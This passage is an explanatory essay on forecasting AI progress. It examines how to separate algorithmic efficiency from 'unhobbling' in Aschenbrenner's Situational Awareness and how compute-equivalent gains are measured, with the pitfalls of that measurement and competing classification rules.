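# Separating unhobbling from algorithmic efficiency in accounts of AI progress

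## The three-way split of AI progress

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved quickly since 2019. Forecasters who want to predict further improvement usually begin by asking what caused it. A common answer has three parts: more computing power for training, algorithms that get more out of the same computing power, and a looser group of methods that help a model use abilities it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, named the third part "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. If each part has its own rate of growth, a forecaster can extend the rates a few years ahead and add them up. The sum is right only if every improvement belongs to exactly one part, and several of the most important recent improvements are hard to assign to just one.

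### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights by training, which has two main stages. The first, pre-training, needs the most data and computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer questions helpfully.

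Post-training is all the training developers do after that. They may train the base model further on a chosen set of examples, called fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference with every request, so a method that makes answers longer can raise the cost of every answer without changing the cost of training.

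Researchers measure compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a chip carries out. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to produce an answer. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters prefer orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. OOMs add where factors multiply, so growth of 0.5 OOM a year comes to 2 OOMs, a factor of 100, over four years.

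### The techniques that are hard to place

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training. People judge a model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. RLHF turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and then explained why that fitted. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

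In its simplest form, chain-of-thought needs no training, only a prompt that asks for step-by-step work. Reasoning training is post-training that teaches a model to produce long and useful chains of thought, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It needs extra compute during training, and also at inference because the chains are long.

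Tools are outside programs that a model can use, such as a calculator, a web browser or a system that runs code. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. One simple scaffold has a model draft a plan, propose several solutions and then criticise them. When such a system pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, people call it an AI agent.

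These techniques matter more now than they did when Aschenbrenner wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute.

### Aschenbrenner's estimates

The first essay in the series, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares the four years before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with the four years after. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Aschenbrenner uses AGI to mean a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The essay measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

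Aschenbrenner takes his compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ a year later, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Aschenbrenner puts the whole increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), though the low end of his table works out at 2,000 times. That pace is nearly twice the long-run trend of 0.5 OOM a year, which he attributes to a one-off jump from a small experiment to a whole data centre between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

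Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, also grows by about 0.5 OOM a year. The best evidence comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar rate, with wider error bars, for language models. Four years at that rate would give 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He widens this to 1–2 OOMs because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and GPT-4 finished pre-training in 2022, which leaves perhaps two years of algorithmic progress.

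| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Both together | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000, is slightly higher than the trends behind it imply. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOM a year, they give 4 OOMs in four years. To reach 5 with 2 from algorithms, compute has to supply 3, which he calls plausible, while he calls 2 very likely. Later data roughly support the figure of 3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOM, which would come to 2.8 OOMs over four years. For algorithmic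 efficiency, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, roughly 0.3 to 0.8 OOM. That range includes his figure, but it rests on research from 2024, so it is hardly a later check on his estimate.

The last row of the table has no numbers because Aschenbrenner gives no total for unhobbling, which he calls the "hardest to quantify" of the three. He does give sizes for individual techniques:

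- With RLHF, a small model matched a model more than 100 times larger that lacked it, judged by which answers human raters preferred.
- Chain-of-thought can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems.
- On SWE-bench, a test built from real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems. Inside the scaffold of Devin, a coding agent, it solved 14–23%.
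- Epoch AI surveyed techniques of this sort and found that they were typically worth 5 to 30 times more compute on many tests.
- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured several versions built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of its agent tasks, the version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and one with better post-training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%.

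Each of these figures comes from a different test. The hundredfold gain from RLHF is for what people prefer to read, the tenfold gain from chain-of-thought is for mathematics, and the METR percentages can't be converted into compute. Aschenbrenner does not try to combine the figures into a yearly rate, because they can't be added together.

He expects unhobbling to come from three sources in the years to 2027: models will take in much more background about the task, learn to operate a computer as a person does, and think for longer. He estimates an equivalent in training compute only for the last. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of coherent reasoning, which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months, with 4 OOMs more inference compute. In experiments with the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra inference compute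 substituted for 1 OOM of extra training compute. He reasons that if language models followed the same rule, the 4 OOMs would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is a big assumption, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner. If it holds, longer thinking alone would equal more than half of his five-OOM forecast, which does not include it.

### Where the essay's own categories overlap

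Aschenbrenner introduces RLHF, chain-of-thought, tools and scaffolding, all forms of unhobbling, as "simple algorithmic improvements". Algorithmic efficiency also consists of algorithmic improvements, so he distinguishes the two by whether a change improves the base model or gets more out of it. Algorithmic efficiencies are "within-paradigm" improvements that produce better base models. They act as multipliers on compute, so a developer might reach the same performance with a tenth of the training compute. Unhobbling is "paradigm-expanding/application-expanding" progress, which unlocks what a base model can already do.

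Many cases are easy to classify under this rule. A better way of adjusting the weights in pre-training improves the base model, while a prompt that asks for step-by-step work leaves it unchanged. Other entries on Aschenbrenner's own list are harder to classify, such as context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. He files it under unhobbling, but he also calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", because a small model with 100,000 relevant tokens of context can beat a much larger one with 4,000. By his own definition, a compute efficiency gain belongs under algorithmic efficiency.

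Longer thinking raises a different problem. In the main text, Aschenbrenner supposes that a model already has most of the raw capability and needs only "a few extra skills", such as correcting its own errors, which a small amount of reinforcement learning might supply. In a footnote, he adds that these skills will require a new kind of training, because the internet has very little text that records a month of someone's private reasoning. If a model has to learn a skill from new training, it is not obvious that it had the skill all along. Reasoning training now does what he described, and experiments are needed to determine how much of the ability models had before it.

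The evidence for the two categories also overlaps. To show how fast algorithms improve, Aschenbrenner estimates that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. He gets there in two steps. Minerva, a Google model, reached 50% only by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer, which he estimates made it about 20 times as expensive as GPT-4. GPT-4 cost roughly 30 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a later Google model with a similar score. Multiplying the two gives 600, or 2.8 orders of magnitude. But the first step comes almost entirely from dropping the 64 attempts, and repeated sampling improves a fixed model's results at inference, which is much closer to scaffolding than to efficient training. A few pages later, he uses MATH as evidence for unhobbling, because better post-training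 had raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72%. Such post-training would also let a cheaper model reach 50%, and so would lower the cost he uses to illustrate algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner warns that these are inference costs and may not carry over to training.

Aschenbrenner says that all three parts can be tracked in effective compute, but he notes in the caption of his main graph that it shows only base models and leaves out unhobbling. A later chart includes unhobbling but is labeled a "rough illustration". He concedes that unhobbling is hard to put on one scale with the other two parts, yet in the same sentence he judges its gains to be at least roughly as large as theirs, a comparison that needs such a scale. Leaving unhobbling out of the headline number was the cautious choice, and it keeps the worst of this confusion out of the five-OOM forecast.

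Anyone who wants a total for all three parts has to estimate the size of unhobbling, and can go wrong in two ways. They may count a single gain, such as a higher mathematics score after better post-training, as both algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. They may also see models improve by more than the measured inputs predict and attribute the difference to unhobbling without identifying any technique that produced it.

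## Measuring an improvement in units of training compute

Improvements in mathematics scores, error rates in predicting text and ratings from human judges are measured in different units. To add them up, forecasters convert each one into training compute by estimating how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique that produced it.

### The scaling curve and effective compute

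The conversion depends on scaling laws, the fairly predictable curves along which performance rises as developers train models of one design with more compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter simplifies such a curve to a straight line on a graph, with training compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs) on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Better algorithms or data move the line to the left, because a developer needs less compute to reach any given capability. If a quarter of the old compute is enough, the efficiency gain is 4.

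The same move also raises the line at every budget. A developer who spends as much as before gets a more capable model, and matching that model with the old method would take four times the compute. Effective compute expresses this as a larger budget:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This number is meaningful only relative to the old method and a chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, calls effective compute a relative metric for this reason, and also describes it as harder to measure than training compute.

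Because the two terms multiply, their OOMs add. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early example. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, had grown 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold efficiency gain. In OOMs, that is 5.5 from compute plus 1.4 from algorithms, for a total of 6.9.

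### The compute-equivalent gain

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to train image classifiers from scratch. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to post-training enhancements, their term for prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and other techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Most of these fit what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling a few months later, and his figure of 5 to 30 times for a typical technique comes from their survey.

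They define the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide the two amounts of compute: CEG = *C′* / *C*.

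*C* and *C′* should each be the smallest amount of compute that gives the performance in question. A developer who trains a model too large for its data wastes compute, and the waste distorts the ratio.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because few people can afford to train a large model just to find *C′*. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running their own experiments. Where they could, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. In one experiment on mathematical word problems, a version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This system outscored a larger GPT-3 without a verifier, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The CEG is therefore more than 26, though the comparison can't show how much more.

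When they had no such pair of models, they estimated *C′* from a curve. Their example is an improvement to the verifier itself. Outcome supervision, the usual way to train a verifier, checks only the final answer of each practice solution, so the verifier also learns to approve bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number. In process supervision, people check every step, and the verifier learns to predict their judgement of each one. In an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, process supervision raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points.

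To convert the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues needed to know what compute alone would buy. Lightman and colleagues had also tested a model with roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute, still with outcome supervision, and it scored 72% where the smaller one scored 52%. So a factor of 200 bought 20 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, which is the log-linear assumption, the 8 points are worth 8/20 of that factor on a logarithmic scale:

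CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The same calculation is easier to follow in orders of magnitude (OOMs). A factor of 200 is 2.3 OOMs, so each OOM of training compute adds about 8.7 points. An eight-point gain is therefore equivalent to 0.92 OOM, or about 8 times as much compute.

The CEG grows exponentially with the gain in points, so small errors in the gain have large effects. If process supervision had added 6 points, the CEG would be about 5, and with 10 points it would be 14. Two models are also too few to check whether the line between them is straight.

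A CEG does not include the compute and labour that the technique itself requires. Davidson and colleagues report these separately, and they vary a great deal. Training the original verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used for pre-training, but generating and rating 100 solutions meant that each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Process supervision needed no more compute per answer than the older verifier, but it required 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which they estimate took thousands of hours. With AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, a small model given a million attempts at each problem beat a model that had 100 times the training compute but was given only a thousand attempts. That counts as a CEG of more than 100, although the gain came from using more inference compute. A forecast that adds such a gain to training compute omits the extra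 inference compute needed to achieve it.

Adding several CEGs also assumes that each technique yields the same gain in combination with the others as it does alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small language models. They changed one component of the design or training procedure at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed level of prediction error. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 (1.3 OOMs), but the measured gain from making all the changes together was 7.9 (0.9 OOMs). Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training techniques also yield less in combination when they serve the same task, but they found too few studies that reported both the separate and the combined results.

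### When more compute barely helps

The calculation compares a technique with using more training compute, so the technique's CEG is higher when extra compute helps less, even if the technique's own benefit is unchanged. Suppose that 200 times the compute had bought 10 points in the process-supervision example instead of 20. The technique would still add 8 points, but its CEG would rise from 8 to 200^(8/10), or about 69. If the extra compute had added only 5 points, the CEG would be about 4,800. As the gain from extra compute approaches zero, the CEG grows without limit.

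Minerva, the Google mathematics model that Aschenbrenner used in his cost estimate, is a real case of this. Its developers took PaLM, a general language model, and fine-tuned it on scientific papers from which they had taken care not to strip the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, which means submitting the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to the scores of the plain PaLM models and read off these CEGs:

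| Test | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

A factor of 1,200,000 is 6.1 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grew by at most 4 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is hard to believe that careful data cleaning and a vote were worth over a hundred times as much as that growth, and Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausibly high.

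The problem is that the fitted curve extends the plain PaLM models' trend to thousands of times the training compute of the largest one, although those models covered a range of only about 67 times. A straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely in any case, because test scores can't exceed 100%. A direct comparison supports a more modest claim. On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest plain PaLM, which had used 67 times as much compute, so fine-tuning alone had a CEG of more than 67. This lower bound is solid, but the true value could be almost any larger number.

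The table also shows how much a CEG depends on the test. Majority voting contributes a factor of about 700 on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K (the second column of numbers divided by the first). The voting procedure is the same and both tests cover mathematics, but MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems. On the fitted curve, gaining a point takes far more compute on MATH, the harder test.

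The fitted curve can even fall as compute rises. This happened when Davidson and colleagues made a second set of estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, using a different family of models. On a test called AQuA, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. Chain-of-thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but on a falling curve any improvement corresponds to a smaller model. The formula therefore produced a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. Davidson and colleagues dismiss this estimate as meaningless.

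Sometimes *C′* doesn't exist. Some scaffolds let a model run code, browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, and a bare model that only produces text couldn't do these tasks even with a thousand times more training. *C′* also doesn't exist when an older method improves for a while but levels off below *p\**, because no amount of compute will reach the target. Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG as undefined in that case.

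This matters for any attempt to add up the gains from unhobbling. Davidson and colleagues give no CEG for many of the scaffolds they review, so the typical range of 5 to 30 covers techniques whose benefits a plain model could in principle have matched with more training. It leaves out the changes that made a new kind of task possible. One could compare two scaffolds on the same tasks, as they suggest, but this would measure only the improvement of one over the other, not the gain from having a scaffold at all.

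### The choice of test and target

Even when the curve is well behaved, a CEG applies only to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated the effect of adding a text-retrieval system to a language model, which lets it look up similar passages as it predicts the next word. The CEG was 43 on one collection of text and between 8 and 17 on another, while two others showed almost no improvement. More training compute usually helps with a wide range of tasks, but many post-training techniques help with only a few, so a technique with a CEG of 5 on one test isn't necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute.

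Published results probably tend to overstate gains. Researchers have reasons to report the tests on which their technique does best, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes the technique look good. Poorly trained baselines also inflate the results. The largest PaLM had seen too little data for its size, so its score understates what that much compute could achieve. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their chain-of-thought estimate with models that were probably better trained, they got 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests, compared with 9 or more on several tests with PaLM. The new tests also involved less mathematics, so training quality may explain only part of the drop.

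The measured gain depends on the required score as well as the test. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. They set the target at AlexNet's final accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. But AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30. The last 0.3 percentage points took nearly a third of AlexNet's compute, and including them raises the measured gain for every later network.

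The later networks were similarly sensitive. Hernandez and Brown changed the schedule for adjusting the step size during training so that accuracy rose smoothly instead of jumping at fixed points. This often improved the measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

The differences are larger still over a wider range of targets, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. It may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. The choice of target alone can change the measured pace of progress in image recognition by about a factor of ten.

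The study behind that summary, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), avoids choosing a target by fitting a statistical model in which performance depends on both training compute and the year. It estimates that the passage of about nine months adds as much performance as a doubling of compute, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that this method needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

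Ho also doubts that any single measure of performance captures progress. Language models' error in predicting text has fallen fairly steadily over the years, but context length grew slowly until about 2022, then dramatically after researchers introduced a faster way to compute one of the network's main operations. Whether progress looks steady or sudden therefore depends on the measure.

### Extra compute or saved compute

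Ho's note raises a further problem with the direction of the comparison. Someone measuring algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2024 could ask how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the performance of the 2024 methods, or how much less compute the 2024 methods need to match the performance of the 2020 ones. People often treat the two as the same number.

An improvement can be measured by how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one, or by how much less the new method needs to match the old one. The two measures agree if the methods' scaling curves are parallel, because the horizontal distance between the curves is then the same everywhere. Otherwise they can differ, even though both are correct. Suppose that at 10²⁴ FLOP, an old method scores 40 points and gains 10 with every order of magnitude (OOM) of compute, while a new method scores 60 and gains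 20 per OOM. The old method needs two more OOMs to reach 60, so by the first measure the improvement is a factor of 100. The new method needs one OOM less to score 40, so by the second measure it is a factor of 10.

Real curves differ in slope. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a lenient error target and 29 times less to reach a strict one. Ho notes that we have little reliable experimental evidence on how far the two directions diverge in general, though he expects the gap to widen when the methods are many years apart.

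The literature uses both definitions. Davidson and colleagues fix the budget of the improved model and ask how much extra compute the unimproved one would need, although they call the opposite definition equally valid. Gundlach and colleagues fix the budget of the old method and ask how much compute the new one saves, and they also call the result a CEG. Hernandez and Brown measured a saving too, since their later networks only had to match AlexNet. Effective compute, by contrast, measures the extra compute an old method would need. Converting their saving into a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute requires assuming that an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's level holds for vastly larger training runs.

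The two directions differ most for distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's essay describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a more than 30-fold saving. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model. Because distillation relies on a model that already exists, it doesn't let a developer with the largest budget train a better model than before. The saving is therefore relevant to forecasting how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model. It is close to irrelevant to forecasting how capable the next frontier model will be, and adding it to the growth in effective compute for that purpose would be a mistake.

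### A size without a category

None of the four steps depends on what kind of technique produced the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues calculate CEGs for components of the network and for training procedures, which almost everyone would count as algorithmic efficiency. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, do the same for changes in architecture and training, though they warn that their estimates can't account for differences in training data. Davidson and colleagues apply the measure to prompts and scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies it to reasoning training by estimating how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

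This neutrality makes the unit useful because it puts very different techniques on one scale, but it also means that the number can't settle whether a technique is unhobbling or algorithmic efficiency. Process supervision, for example, has a CEG of about 8, or 0.9 OOM. Two forecasters could accept the experiment, the curve and that figure but still classify the technique differently. One might call it unhobbling, since the verifier selects among solutions that the model could already write. The other might call it algorithmic efficiency, since it is a better way to train a verifier and doesn't increase the compute needed to produce an answer.

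## Rules for telling efficiency from unhobbling

To put a technique such as process supervision in one category or the other, a forecaster needs a rule. Researchers have used or suggested five approaches, often without stating them as rules:

- The stage rule counts gains from pre-training as efficiency and puts later gains elsewhere.
- Under the effect rule, efficiency produces a better base model, and unhobbling releases what the base model already has.
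- Under the measurability rule, a gain is efficiency if someone can express it as a saving in training compute.
- The resource rule separates techniques that save training compute from techniques that spend more inference compute.
- The single-category approach draws no line and calls everything software progress.

A few cases show where these differ. Suppose a developer finds a better optimiser, the procedure that works out how much to change each weight during training. The developer also cleans a large collection of scientific text by removing duplicates and repairing damaged mathematical notation. The developer could use the cleaned text in pre-training, or leave pre-training unchanged and fine-tune the finished model on that text.

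The optimiser is easier to classify than the cleaned text. It works during pre-training, gives a better base model for the same compute, has a gain that experiments can measure and adds no compute when the model answers, so every rule that separates the two categories counts it as efficiency. Aschenbrenner does too. His examples of efficiency gains include a set of changes to the standard training recipe, among them a newer optimiser, that together gave a sixfold gain at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so the size of an efficiency gain can be uncertain even when its category is clear.

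### Sorting by training stage

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count only improvements made up to the end of pre-training. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to predict text with a given level of error fell between 2012 and 2023. They name better network designs, optimisers and software as sources of progress, and add that better data can let a model learn from a much smaller dataset. They leave out chain-of-thought prompting, improvements to fine-tuning and methods that search through possible answers, because these improve models that are already trained.

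Their equations show where cleaner pre-training data would fit. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Gains in algorithmic efficiency have the same effect as giving the model more weights or more training text. If cleaning the data makes each token as useful as two uncleaned ones, effective data doubles, and so does effective compute. This counts as a twofold efficiency gain, measured in the same unit as a gain from a better optimiser.

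Davidson and colleagues' survey covers the other side of the same distinction, post-training enhancements. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the International AI Safety Report 2026, also discusses training efficiency separately from "post-training algorithms", which include fine-tuning, tools and the wording of prompts.

Under this rule, cleaned text counts as efficiency if it is used in pre-training and as a post-training enhancement if it is used in fine-tuning. Minerva's cleaned scientific text, for example, is in that survey only because Google used it for fine-tuning. If Google had mixed the same text into PaLM's original training run, the gain would have counted as efficiency, even though the text, and probably much of what the model learned from it, would have been the same.

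Text retrieval has the same problem. Developers can train a model with a retrieval system from the start, which makes it part of the network's design, or add one to a finished model using less than 3.3% of the pre-training compute.

This can distort a forecast. Suppose developers gradually move their best data from fine-tuning into pre-training. Measured efficiency would grow faster and post-training gains more slowly, even if the finished models kept improving at the same rate. A forecaster who extended the two trends separately would mistake this shift in when the data is used for a change in the pace of research.

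Ho and colleagues set post-training gains aside, but they do not claim that those gains release abilities the model already had. Equating "after pre-training" with "unhobbling" adds that assumption, and some post-training may well teach new abilities.

### Sorting by what the base model already has

Aschenbrenner's distinction between improving a base model and getting more out of it is meant to capture this difference. The cleaned pre-training text clearly counts as efficiency under this distinction. The fine-tuning case depends on whether the text taught the model mathematics or got it to use mathematics it had already learned. Minerva's fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as PaLM's pre-training, while the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took less than 1%. The model probably learned a good deal from a run as large as Minerva's, though compute is only a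 rough guide to what a model learned.

If the text did teach the model something, the gain doesn't fit naturally into either category under the effect rule. The original base model is no better than before, and fine-tuning hasn't brought out an ability it already had. One could call the fine-tuned model a new base model and count the gain as efficiency, but then any post-trained model could be called a new base model too.

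The rule also needs a test for whether a model "already has" an ability. One test is whether the model ever produces the right answer in many attempts. A stricter one is whether a better prompt is enough to produce it reliably, and a looser one might allow a small amount of further training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts passes the first test but may fail the second. With enough attempts, a model can also guess any short answer, so the first test needs a cutoff, which the definition of unhobbling doesn't provide.

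Aschenbrenner doesn't choose between such tests. In his opening pages, he describes unhobbling as unlocking latent capabilities "and giving them tools", which goes beyond releasing abilities the model already has. A model with a calculator gets the right product of two large numbers because the calculator does the multiplication, so the ability was never in the base model.

*Situational Awareness* discusses reinforcement learning under both algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. The part on algorithmic efficiency raises the worry that developers will run out of text from the internet, and discusses reinforcement learning as one way to learn more from limited data. The example is AlphaGo, a program that first imitated expert games of Go, then played millions of games against itself and became better than any human. But *Situational Awareness* counts reinforcement learning that teaches a language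 model to correct its own errors as unhobbling. The two uses may differ in degree, since AlphaGo learned moves that no human would have played, while correcting errors could require only a few extra skills. A developer who runs reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, may be both improving algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling the model.

Despite these problems, the effect rule is the only one of the five that implies something about the future. Aschenbrenner says unhobblings are "likely finite", which makes sense if they draw on a fixed stock of unused ability. This argument doesn't apply to post-training that teaches new skills, which can continue as long as developers find useful problems. A forecaster who sorts gains by stage and then predicts that gains from the later stages will run out has switched to the effect rule.

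### Sorting by whether the gain converts into compute

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress more finely. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says that he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models. He lists five kinds of algorithmic progress:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as network designs and optimisers. Apart from the transformer itself, he thinks these have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
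- Methods that let models handle longer contexts, which he considers very important but can't put a number on.
- Optimisations for particular chips and training setups. These save time and money without changing the number of operations, and they have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including work by paid experts, text that other models generate, and the removal of bad text.
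- Changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including RLHF, reasoning training, tools, and the ability to handle images and other kinds of input.

As a check, Byrnes applies the list to nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, while training GPT-2 seven years earlier cost roughly $43,000, about 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses, and other combinations would fit just as well, but they show how cleaner pre-training data could be the largest single factor in an efficiency gain.

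Byrnes separates data from algorithms regardless of stage, so the cleaned text falls in the same group whether a developer uses it in pre-training or fine-tuning. This is an advantage over the stage rule, but his last group is a problem.

A commenter on the post objected that fine-tuning, RLHF and reasoning training can be quantified as efficiency, because a much smaller model with them can match a larger base model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is based on the same reasoning, which is hard to dispute for RLHF, given the hundredfold figure Aschenbrenner cites.

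The commenter's other argument, which points in the opposite direction, is that reasoning training made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they had been far out of reach for models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. If no realistic amount of extra pre-training would have enabled the older models to do these tasks, reasoning training can't be assigned a CEG on them. The gain could then be quantified on moderately hard tests but not on the hardest ones. Byrnes and the commenter can both be right if they have different tests in mind.

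The commenter also disputes the line between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, learned entirely from games against itself. The algorithm produced this data, so the commenter would count the whole gain as algorithmic. In reasoning training, even problems written by people are of little use without the reinforcement learning method that trains the model on them. When neither part works alone, it isn't obvious which one caused more of the improvement.

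Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to play down these techniques. He wanted to know whether they could explain the published rates of efficiency growth, including the one from Ho and colleagues, who scored models on predicting text. RLHF and reasoning training improve answers to questions and problems, so they are largely irrelevant to a rate measured that way. This narrower claim is sound, but it is about what one study measured and doesn't justify a general category of unquantifiable progress.

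Measurability doesn't sort even Byrnes's own list consistently. He can't quantify the gain from longer contexts and doesn't know the size of the gain from better data, yet he keeps both out of the unquantifiable group. The result also depends on the measure used. He expects better data to improve benchmark scores and practical use more than text prediction, so the same cleaned text could look valuable on one measure and almost useless on the other. Worse, a technique could move from unhobbling to efficiency just because someone published the missing scaling curve.

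### Sorting by the kind of compute

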